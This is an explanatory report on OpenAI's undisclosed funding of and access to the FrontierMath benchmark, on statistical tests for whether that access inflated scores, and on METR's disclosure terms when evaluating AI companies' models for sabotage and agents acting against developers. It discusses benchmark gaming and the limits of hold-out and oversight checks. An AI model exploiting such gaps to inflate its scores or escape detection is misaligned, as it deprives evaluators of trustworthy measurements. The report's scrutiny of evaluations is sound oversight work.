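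At those rates, the fees for 300 questions would total $90,000 to $300,000, not counting staff, checking and monthly pay. An estimate of $400,000 to $2 million circulated online in January 2025, but it is a poor guide because it relied partly on Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, an advertisement for a separate benchmark of about 1,000 problems. The question fees would have been less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's April 2024 grant, which suggests that Epoch AI might have managed without OpenAI's money, though it had a lot of other work to fund.

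The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI's statement of 23 January 2025, describes this history.

Contributors' non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, so they did not stop mathematicians from asking about the funding or discussing it. Still, the security rules would have given most people the impression that Epoch AI was keeping the problems away from AI companies in general.

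### From the first paper to the apology

Epoch AI released the FrontierMath paper on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Two days later, users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, were discussing the benchmark in the forum thread *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...* (Eric, Rute and McGuinness, 2024). Jason Rute, an AI researcher, asked what Epoch AI was, why it had made the benchmark and whether the problems were private. Ivan Eric relayed a reply from one of the benchmark's authors on X, which said that Epoch AI did not share the dataset publicly, apart from a few examples, and took contamination "very seriously". The reply was accurate but incomplete, and it gave readers little reason to suspect that OpenAI owned the problems.

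On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper that added the sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." "Support" could have meant advice or free use of OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI did not mention ownership or access to the answers in the acknowledgement.

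Few people seem to have noticed the acknowledgement. Members of the Lean forum discussed o3's score for the next three days. One, Auguste Poiroux, suspected a marketing exercise, because earlier models had scored 2% under a tight limit on answer length. Another asked whether the industry had a standard procedure for who sees what when a company runs a private model on a private benchmark. Nobody in the thread mentioned OpenAI's part in creating the test. They were unusually interested in the subject, so the acknowledgement can't have done much to inform anyone else.

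In mid-January an anonymous LessWrong user described the connection, claiming that contributors still did not know of OpenAI's funding after the o3 announcement and that most had expected their problems to stay private and be used only by Epoch AI. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied on the site, admitting the mistake and confirming that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI "has the dataset" and that Epoch AI had not yet verified o3's 25% score, though he personally believed it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reproduces both statements.

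Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, gathered contributors' reactions and wrote on X that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially to FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked, and that most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. Her post shows that the anonymous author was not alone, but not how common the feeling was, because six is about a tenth of the contributors and people with a grievance are more likely to respond.

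Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune on 21 January that OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it had used the problems to train o3. The article's title, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, on OpenAI's presentation of o3, not on Epoch AI's conduct. Epoch AI published its statement two days later.

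### What OpenAI bought

The table sets out the terms as Epoch AI described them, followed by the promise about training, which was only verbal.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Commission | Epoch AI produces 300 advanced problems for testing AI |
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the problems, including those in the hold-out set |
| Access | OpenAI receives the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem hold-out set |
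| Testing | Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show questions or answers to anyone else |
| Public disclosure | Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role |
| Contributors | Epoch AI could tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work |
| Training | OpenAI promised verbally not to train models on the problems |

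Epoch AI called OpenAI's ownership typical of commissioned work. That is fair for most research that a company orders for its own use, but Epoch AI offered FrontierMath to the public as a way of comparing companies, one of which now owned the questions. The best defence of the deal is the testing term, which, as described, let Epoch AI publish a poor result for OpenAI without asking the company first.

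OpenAI's control over disclosure is harder to defend. Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role before the paper came out in November, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The role therefore stayed hidden for the six weeks in which FrontierMath was earning its reputation, and the public learned of it on the day OpenAI announced a record score. The contract let OpenAI choose the timing, whether it planned the delay or was just slow to reply.

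#### The hold-out set

A hold-out set is a group of problems whose solutions the evaluator keeps from developers to detect inflated scores. Epoch AI's staff gave conflicting accounts of theirs. Besiroglu wrote of a set "unseen-by-OpenAI" that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", as though it were ready for use, while Glazer said that Epoch AI was still developing it. An Effective Altruism Forum user, bruce, who compiled the competing statements, pointed out that the set did not yet exist. By 23 January, Epoch AI was "finalizing" it, and OpenAI was going to receive the problem statements, although Besiroglu had described the set as unseen.

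Glazer had promised a test on problems OpenAI had not seen, and had called it "airtight". In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the contract made the test a sham. He reasoned that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could hire others to do the same, or pay the original writers for their solutions. He compared the company to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions early and has plenty of help preparing the answers.

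Romer is right that withholding solutions is weaker protection than withholding questions. But his conclusion depends on when Epoch AI tested o3, which it did not specify. If it did so before handing over the problem statements, Glazer could still have kept his promise for that model, though not for later ones. If a company had merely trained on the solutions it had, its model would do worse on the 50 hold-out problems than on the rest, which would reveal the training. To defeat this check, OpenAI would have had to cheat deliberately. Romer thought technology companies would do so if it benefited them, while Glazer thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie.

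#### The verbal promise

Besiroglu told LessWrong readers that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI did not mention the agreement in its written statement roughly five days later, which is odd, since critics most wanted reassurance on that point. An unwritten promise is hard to enforce, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

It was also narrow, because a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. The company can run many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* guessed at another use. Some models improve with the help of a second model that grades each step of their reasoning, and FrontierMath's solutions would be good material for checking that grader. The post did not accuse OpenAI of training on the problems,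 reasoning that they were worth more to the company as a clean test. It called for written terms covering training, validation and evaluation separately.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after it fixed o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. If so, OpenAI did not use the problems to guide o3's development, which is more than it had promised. But his account covered only past models, and OpenAI still had the problems when it built the next ones. Later tests bear on the separate question of whether its access affected any scores.

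### Two accounts of what the contract allowed

Besiroglu at first put much of the blame on the contract, writing that it "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and from revealing that OpenAI could see much of the dataset. Epoch AI later said that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project.

Both can be true if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but not from saying it had a sponsor. Besiroglu's reply supports this reading, because he added that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians, though not systematically, that it had funding from an AI company, without naming the company. His first explanation would nevertheless have led a reader to think that Epoch AI could not disclose the funding at all, when the contract kept only OpenAI's name and, apparently, the details of its access confidential.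 Epoch AI could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying for the problems, but it did not.

After 20 December, Epoch AI had permission to name OpenAI and announce the partnership publicly, so it could have written to the contributors that week. Several commenters suspected that it had kept quiet because some contributors would have refused to work for an AI company. No document supports this, and Besiroglu called the inconsistent communication a mistake. A small organisation in which one person negotiates with the sponsor and another recruits the writers could easily fail to pass the news on. But the failure continued for about a month after the secrecy ended, which makes it harder to excuse.

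Some contributors guessed that OpenAI was funding the project. Lionel Levine, a mathematician who contributed, wrote that it had been clear from the start, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. He drafted an email withdrawing because he thought the project did less for safety, relative to its effect on AI capabilities, than his other research. He never sent it, and later judged that he had been right to stay.

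### Hidden funding, unequal access and consent

Critics often combined three complaints that call for different remedies, one of which was secrecy towards the public. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on FrontierMath it would be "game over for mathematicians". OpenAI then announced a score of 25% on the benchmark. In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, Buzzard wrote that he felt "tricked" into supplying publicity for the company. Rute thought Buzzard had also been misled about the benchmark's difficulty, because Epoch AI had made all of it sound like research-level mathematics when about a quarter was much easier. Disclosing the funding would not have corrected that impression, though it might have made Buzzard warier of giving a quotation.

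Joseph Myers, another member of the forum, explained why mathematicians took the secrecy so badly. In their field, anyone can look up research grants in public databases, and papers routinely name their funders. Rute, who noted his own conflict of interest as an AI researcher, still thought critics were being too hard on Epoch AI. Most earlier mathematics benchmarks were public, so any company could have trained on them, and people had broadly trusted OpenAI and Google when they said they tried not to. He saw OpenAI's early access to one more benchmark as no reason to withdraw that trust. But the public benchmarks had not been presented as private, so readers knew how much to discount the results.

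Unequal access would have been a problem even if Epoch AI had announced the contract immediately. OpenAI could run its models on most of the problems whenever it liked and see which they got wrong. Its competitors could not see the problems without OpenAI's written permission and had to rely on Epoch AI to test their models. Commenters on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* disagreed about how much this helped OpenAI. One argued that frequent testing makes it easier to improve a model quickly, and another that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar set with only a short delay. The second argument weakens the charge that FrontierMath sped up AI development, but it does little to show that the comparison between companies' models was fair, because competitors would have needed access to the same test.

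The contributors' complaint is about consent. They sold their work to a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, and some would not have sold it to OpenAI. Several had been worried about the dangers of advanced AI and did not want to help a company build it faster. They might also have asked for more money, because people often accept less from a nonprofit than from a rich company. In 2025, after the sponsorship had become public, Epoch AI recruited writers for a harder set of problems called Tier 4. It offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, compared with a top rate of $1,000 in the earlier advertisement. The new problems were much harder to write, so the difference does not prove that Epoch AI underpaid the first group, but that group had no chance to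 negotiate knowing who the buyer was.

Epoch AI's answer to this complaint was the weakest of the three. It needed OpenAI's agreement to tell the public and to change who had access, but it could have told the contributors, without anyone's agreement, that an AI company was paying.

### The apology and the new rules

Besiroglu wrote that "we own this error" and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians. In its 23 January statement, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had "not communicated clearly enough" about its relationship with OpenAI. The contract had required the secrecy, so this was a milder admission. Epoch AI did not address its November assurances about contamination.

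Epoch AI promised to contact the contributors individually and adopted two rules. Contributors would have access to information about industry funding and about who could see the data before joining a project. Epoch AI would also publicly disclose the sponsorship of benchmarks and any data access agreements, without waiting to be asked. If Epoch AI follows the second rule, it cannot again sign a contract that lets the sponsor decide when to disclose.

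The rules require openness but do not stop a company from owning a benchmark or having privileged access to it. In the same statement, Epoch AI announced that OpenAI had commissioned even harder problems, which became Tier 4. Epoch AI gathered about 30 mathematicians in Berkeley in the spring of 2025 to finish the set. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025), an account by one mathematician with help from five others, describes a $1,500 stipend and a non-disclosure agreement that again covered only the problems. Some mathematicians had ignored Epoch AI's earlier requests because they did not recognise the sender or did not want the money. Asok calls the meeting "Epoch AI-sponsored" and does not mention OpenAI's commission, but this is weak evidence about what participants were told, since the commission was public by then.

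Epoch AI now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. It also commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". However, its client list may leave out small engagements, so it could omit a minor contract that gave a company access to data, even though the commitment covers such contracts.

Epoch AI went further with a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI developed it independently and is its sole owner. There are no secret answers to protect, but each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. Any party can buy access to the verifiers, though OpenAI is the only buyer so far. On the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI commits to granting access uniformly and never exclusively.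 This commitment addresses the complaint about unequal access by changing the access terms, whereas the January 2025 rules only required Epoch AI to disclose them.

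## Whether OpenAI's access changed the FrontierMath scores, 2025 to 2026

Epoch AI could not check o3's 25.2% score when OpenAI announced it in December 2024, because the hold-out set was unfinished and remained so a month later. Glazer had promised to test o3 on those problems, but no result appears to be public. The available evidence is Epoch AI's retest of the version of o3 that OpenAI later released, plus four comparisons of newer OpenAI models on problems the company could and could not see.

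### The retest of o3

On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI reported that the released o3 had solved about 10% of FrontierMath, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The December score was 25%, but the model and the problems had changed since then, and OpenAI had probably used far more computing power in its December test. The drop therefore does not prove that the December score was inflated, though people who already suspected OpenAI could read it that way.

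Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version of o3 for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Results from the ARC Prize Foundation support this. On its separate benchmark of reasoning puzzles, the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Access to FrontierMath could not have raised the preview's score on those puzzles.

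The computing budget probably mattered as well. Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and of a smaller model, o3-mini, each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's retest of o3 came close to OpenAI's lower score. Glazer did not know how OpenAI got the higher scores, but suggested extreme computing power, extra tools or a majority vote among many attempts. He had the transcripts of the high-scoring o3-mini run, which were extremely long and showed the model catching its own errors and backtracking, which a model reciting memorised answers would have little need to do.

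OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI reported 11%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was exasperated by the threefold difference and thought OpenAI was probably tuning its models on FrontierMath, at least indirectly.

When Epoch AI later gave OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times as many tokens, the model's score rose from 25% to 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Over 32 attempts at every problem, GPT-5 solved 46% at least once. Nothing suggests that OpenAI counted o3's score by combining attempts in this way, but the same model can produce very different percentages depending on the token budget and scoring method.

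The choice of problems cannot explain the whole drop in o3's score. OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems and Epoch AI tested it on 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI's score of 25.2% means o3 solved about 45 problems. If the larger set included all 180, and o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the others, it would still have scored about 16%.

The retest therefore supports the complaint that OpenAI advertised a score customers could not get from the model it later sold. It is poor evidence that answers leaked, because the changes in model and budget could explain the gap on their own.

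### How large a gap would count as evidence

A better test is to compare one model's scores, from the same run, on the problems OpenAI could see and on the hold-out problems. Because the model, budget and scaffold (the software that passes problems to the model and lets it run code) are the same for both sets, a higher score on the visible problems could be evidence that the model was trained on their solutions.

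Chance can also produce large gaps between the two scores because there are so few hold-out problems. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from its true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true score p on n problems. At a true score of 25%, that is 6.1 points on 50 hold-out problems and 2.7 points on 250 visible ones. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6.7 points. By the usual convention, a gap is distinguishable from chance only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points here.

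A model could thus score 37% on the visible problems and 25% on the hold-out set without being flagged. Even if leaked solutions had added 13 points to the visible score, chance would push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 19 points for the test to detect inflation four times in five. Running the model again reduces the random variation in its score but does not add problems to the hold-out set, and the number of those problems is the main constraint.

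### The published comparisons

Epoch AI has published hold-out comparisons for three OpenAI models. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes different terms of access for the original benchmark, now called Tiers 1–3, and the harder Tier 4. Excluding a few public samples, Tiers 1–3 had 290 problems. OpenAI had the statements of all of them and the solutions to 237. Tier 4 had 48 problems, and OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28. It had neither for the other 20, so the Tier 4 hold-out set is the stricter one. Romer's objection, that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the hold-out problems, does not apply to those 20, which the company has never received.

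The scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, respectively. Epoch AI gave percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, and the table adds the corresponding numbers of problems.

| Model | Date | Set | Visible to OpenAI | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (solved in either of two runs) | Late 2025 | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
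| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the hold-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen, than on the problems it could see. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern. Epoch AI correctly concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But if the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100, by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The hold-out problems may be easier. If so, the comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI could have inflated its models' scores on the problems it could see and still left them below the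 hold-out scores.

Epoch AI could settle this by publishing separate scores on the 20 hold-out problems and the other 28 for models from companies that never had access to the problems. If Google's and Anthropic's models also did far better on the hold-out problems, the problems themselves would explain the difference. If only OpenAI's models did relatively well on the other 28, that would be a reason for suspicion. All four published comparisons cover OpenAI's models.

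On Tiers 1–3, which have more problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the hold-out problems, a gap in the direction critics would expect. Epoch AI correctly called the difference statistically insignificant. With 53 hold-out problems and a score near 50%, a gap would need to be about 15 points to be significant, and chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more points in either direction about one time in six.

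But a gap too small to prove inflation can still affect a ranking. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores on Tiers 1–3 of 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 43.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the 53 hold-out problems, slightly below Claude's score on the whole set. This doesn't show that the lead came from access, because Claude's score on the hold-out problems is not public and might also be lower. But the hold-out test could miss inflation larger than the 6.2-point lead OpenAI reported.

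### What hold-out problems cannot detect

The comparison is designed to detect a model that has learned particular answers, and would largely miss one that had trained on similar problems. OpenAI could study the visible problems, commission thousands in the same style and train on those, which would raise scores on both the visible and the hidden problems. If OpenAI chose among experimental versions by their scores on the visible problems, much of any gain would carry over to the hidden ones.

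Such tuning would be wrong if it only made a model better at problems with short, computer-checkable answers, because a higher FrontierMath score would then exaggerate progress in mathematics. No hold-out set drawn from the same benchmark could reveal that. If the tuning made the model better at mathematics itself, the higher score would be accurate.

Testing also weakens the secrecy of the hold-out problems. Epoch AI usually tests a company's model on the company's own servers, so the company receives the text of each problem. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI recognises the risk, and ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers "for data security". After the first test of an OpenAI model, the Tier 4 hold-out problems stay secret only if OpenAI neither keeps nor studies the text it receives.

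After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, a specialist in low-dimensional topology, Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. A memorised answer would not have helped with the new version. Another problem author, Jay Pantone, found that the models had reached valid answers through numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Grading only the final answer allows this for every company's models.

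### The audit OpenAI paid for

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the project as "supported by OpenAI". The review is almost certainly the "FrontierMath Data Audit" that Epoch AI lists among its 2026 work for OpenAI.

Version 2, which Epoch AI released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12, leaving 338. It had estimated at the original release that 7% of problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%.

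OpenAI and every other developer had an interest in the corrections, since a model that answers a faulty problem correctly gets no credit for it. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's digest of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. That is some evidence that OpenAI, the sponsor, did not get special treatment. The evidence would be stronger if Epoch AI published which problems it changed and why, though it could not do so in detail without exposing the problems.

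Errors in the official answers offer another way to look for leaks. Where the official answer was wrong, a model that had not been trained on the solutions should usually have disagreed with it, while a model that had might have repeated the mistake. On one public sample problem, several models did disagree with the official answer. They kept giving the same answer, which Epoch AI marked as wrong until it discovered in January 2026 that it had misstated the problem and the models had solved it as written. The totals for Tiers 1–3 are also consistent with models not having been trained on the solutions. By October 2025, 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run by any model, and the audit later found about 57% free of errors. The match may be a coincidence, and the totals do not show whether these were the same problems. Epoch AI could check, since it has the models' old answers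 and both versions of the answer key, but no such analysis appears to be public.

The audit also weakens the evidence from the hold-out comparisons, which were all made before it. The errors affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If most of those 19 were among the 28 that OpenAI could see, that would help explain why its models did worse on those 28. Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the comparisons on the corrected problems.

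### Rivals without the problems

Developers without special access have also done well. In October 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set records of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Google commissioned the study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. GPT-5 Pro then beat Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem. Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 19% on Tier 4, even though Epoch AI had to mark three of the 48 problems as failures because of technical faults. That was the highest Tier 4 score until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026.

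The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026. OpenAI reported 97.6% for its GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its Tier 4 figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day of the launch. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so these scores correspond to 40 correct answers for Astra and 36, 32 and 34 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI attributed such changes to differences in model version, scaffold and run. Astra's lead over its closest rival was therefore four to eight problems, depending on settings unrelated to who owns the benchmark.

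These gains show that a company can reach high scores without seeing the problems, so OpenAI's high scores are not suspicious in themselves. The gains are much weaker evidence about o3, because Google passed 25% about ten months after OpenAI's announcement, when every leading developer had better methods. Access would have helped most in reaching that score first, and a competitor's later success cannot show whether it did.

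OpenAI's lead extends beyond the benchmark it paid for. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra set a record on an index that pools mathematics benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude models had tended to do worse at mathematics than their general ability would predict. This suggests OpenAI's strength in mathematics is real, though the index probably includes FrontierMath and so is not fully independent of it.

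The strongest evidence against a large effect came on 29 September 2026, when GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in Epoch AI's own run on the private Tier 4 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* on LLM Reference, a site that compiles benchmark results. That score includes every hold-out problem, so the model cannot have needed leaked solutions, but this does not show whether they helped earlier models.

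### Problems with no answer to leak

Epoch AI had already begun a replacement, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved problems. It launched a pilot in January 2026 with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns containing only 1 and −1 in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI set the problem, but a computer can check a proposed grid in moments.

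GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the pilot problems. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), AI had solved three by the end of July 2026, when Epoch AI expanded the set to 50.

Access could still be unequal. A verifier grades attempts automatically, so a company that has one can run a model on a problem thousands of times and know at once if any attempt succeeded. Epoch AI offers to sell any party access to the verifiers, so the price and conditions matter even though the answers are unknown.

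In September 2026 Epoch AI added 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that a model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, so a computer can check the whole argument and not only the final answer. The fixed budget gives every developer's model the same resources, which addresses the problem that made o3's scores so hard to compare.

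## The terms on which AI companies let METR test their models, 2022 to 2026

Once OpenAI had released o3, Epoch AI could test the model and compare its own result with the company's. Outsiders can't repeat much of METR's work this way, because METR often examines models before their release and reads company documents that never become public. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement and on its agreements with the companies, which determine what it may see and publish. Because METR takes no money from AI companies, these agreements would be the easiest way for a company to influence it.

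### Pilots under non-disclosure agreements

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals, as METR was then called, try several early versions of the model. Anthropic ran a similar pilot with Claude. Because some people took this work for auditing, METR wrote on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers discuss their work, that nobody should regard it as having "audited" either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Neither company was formally expected to take the findings into account before release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

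In a passage METR quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement about the released GPT-4 would require fine-tuning the model and testing the final version. The testers could do neither. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The released version could also handle longer texts and solved problems better than the one they tested. The test therefore gave the public little assurance about the model people went on to use.

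### Company approval in 2025

METR's report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, disclosed in a note on independence that METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI could have blocked or changed the report. But a right of approval can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because writers may leave out what they expect its lawyers to reject.

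Later that year METR moved from testing a model to checking a company's own argument about its models. Anthropic had written a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from its tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 fell short of one of its danger thresholds. METR also sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its conclusions depended on and that it needed Anthropic to confirm, similar to one it had used for GPT-5. It asked follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers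 to the checklist.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned to cut from the published version. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts balanced commercial secrecy against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. On balance, METR approved the cuts. They were small, Anthropic had marked each one, and they covered matters such as how the company filters training data. METR recommended summarizing the redacted explanation of how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between successive models, and Anthropic added some detail.

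An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of them by revising its report, but readers would have needed the earlier draft to check whether METR had let some go. METR fixed this problem in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the first version and the revision, with an appendix on how they differed (METR 2026).

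A more serious weakness was that METR mostly had to trust what Anthropic told it. METR conceded that its practices would not have held up if a developer had tried to game the review. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that AI would automate research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

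### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, called this a "meaningful improvement" on arrangements that had required a company's approval.

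METR also explained that the agreements still let a company leave the pilot silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked its private report, the public report could have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective call. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note each removal. So METR's statement that it knew of no other redactions important to its conclusions did not mean that there were no others.

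METR wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, but a rule that removes only doubtful criticism will make every company look slightly better. METR stood by its conclusions but did not say whether it had applied the same test to flattering claims. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

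METR's rules for its own staff also limit what outsiders hear. METR's February 2026 account of its confidentiality measures includes an instruction not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information. Staff may make specific points, such as that one model scored higher on a set of tasks, but should avoid sweeping judgements about a company except in official communications. They refer to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", even with colleagues who know which company is involved.

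Companies would be unlikely to share secrets with METR without such confidentiality rules. In 2026, METR reported two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the confidentiality rules also prevent outsiders from counting the evaluations that METR began and never published.

### The October 2026 terms

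On 14 October 2026 METR published its approach to risk assessment, including rules on transparency. As METR applied those rules the following month, a company may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can now expect to learn whether a company redacted anything, whereas in May METR had decided for itself which redactions were worth mentioning.

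A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This made METR an embedded evaluator, an outside body with continuing access inside a company. Anthropic wrote that such evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), said the team had six people, with company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's analysis.

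The older terms still applied to a short METR review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely. The reviewers had agreed to do it before the new arrangement and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

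The table compares the main engagements. METR charged no fee for any of them, so the payment column lists only what companies gave in kind.

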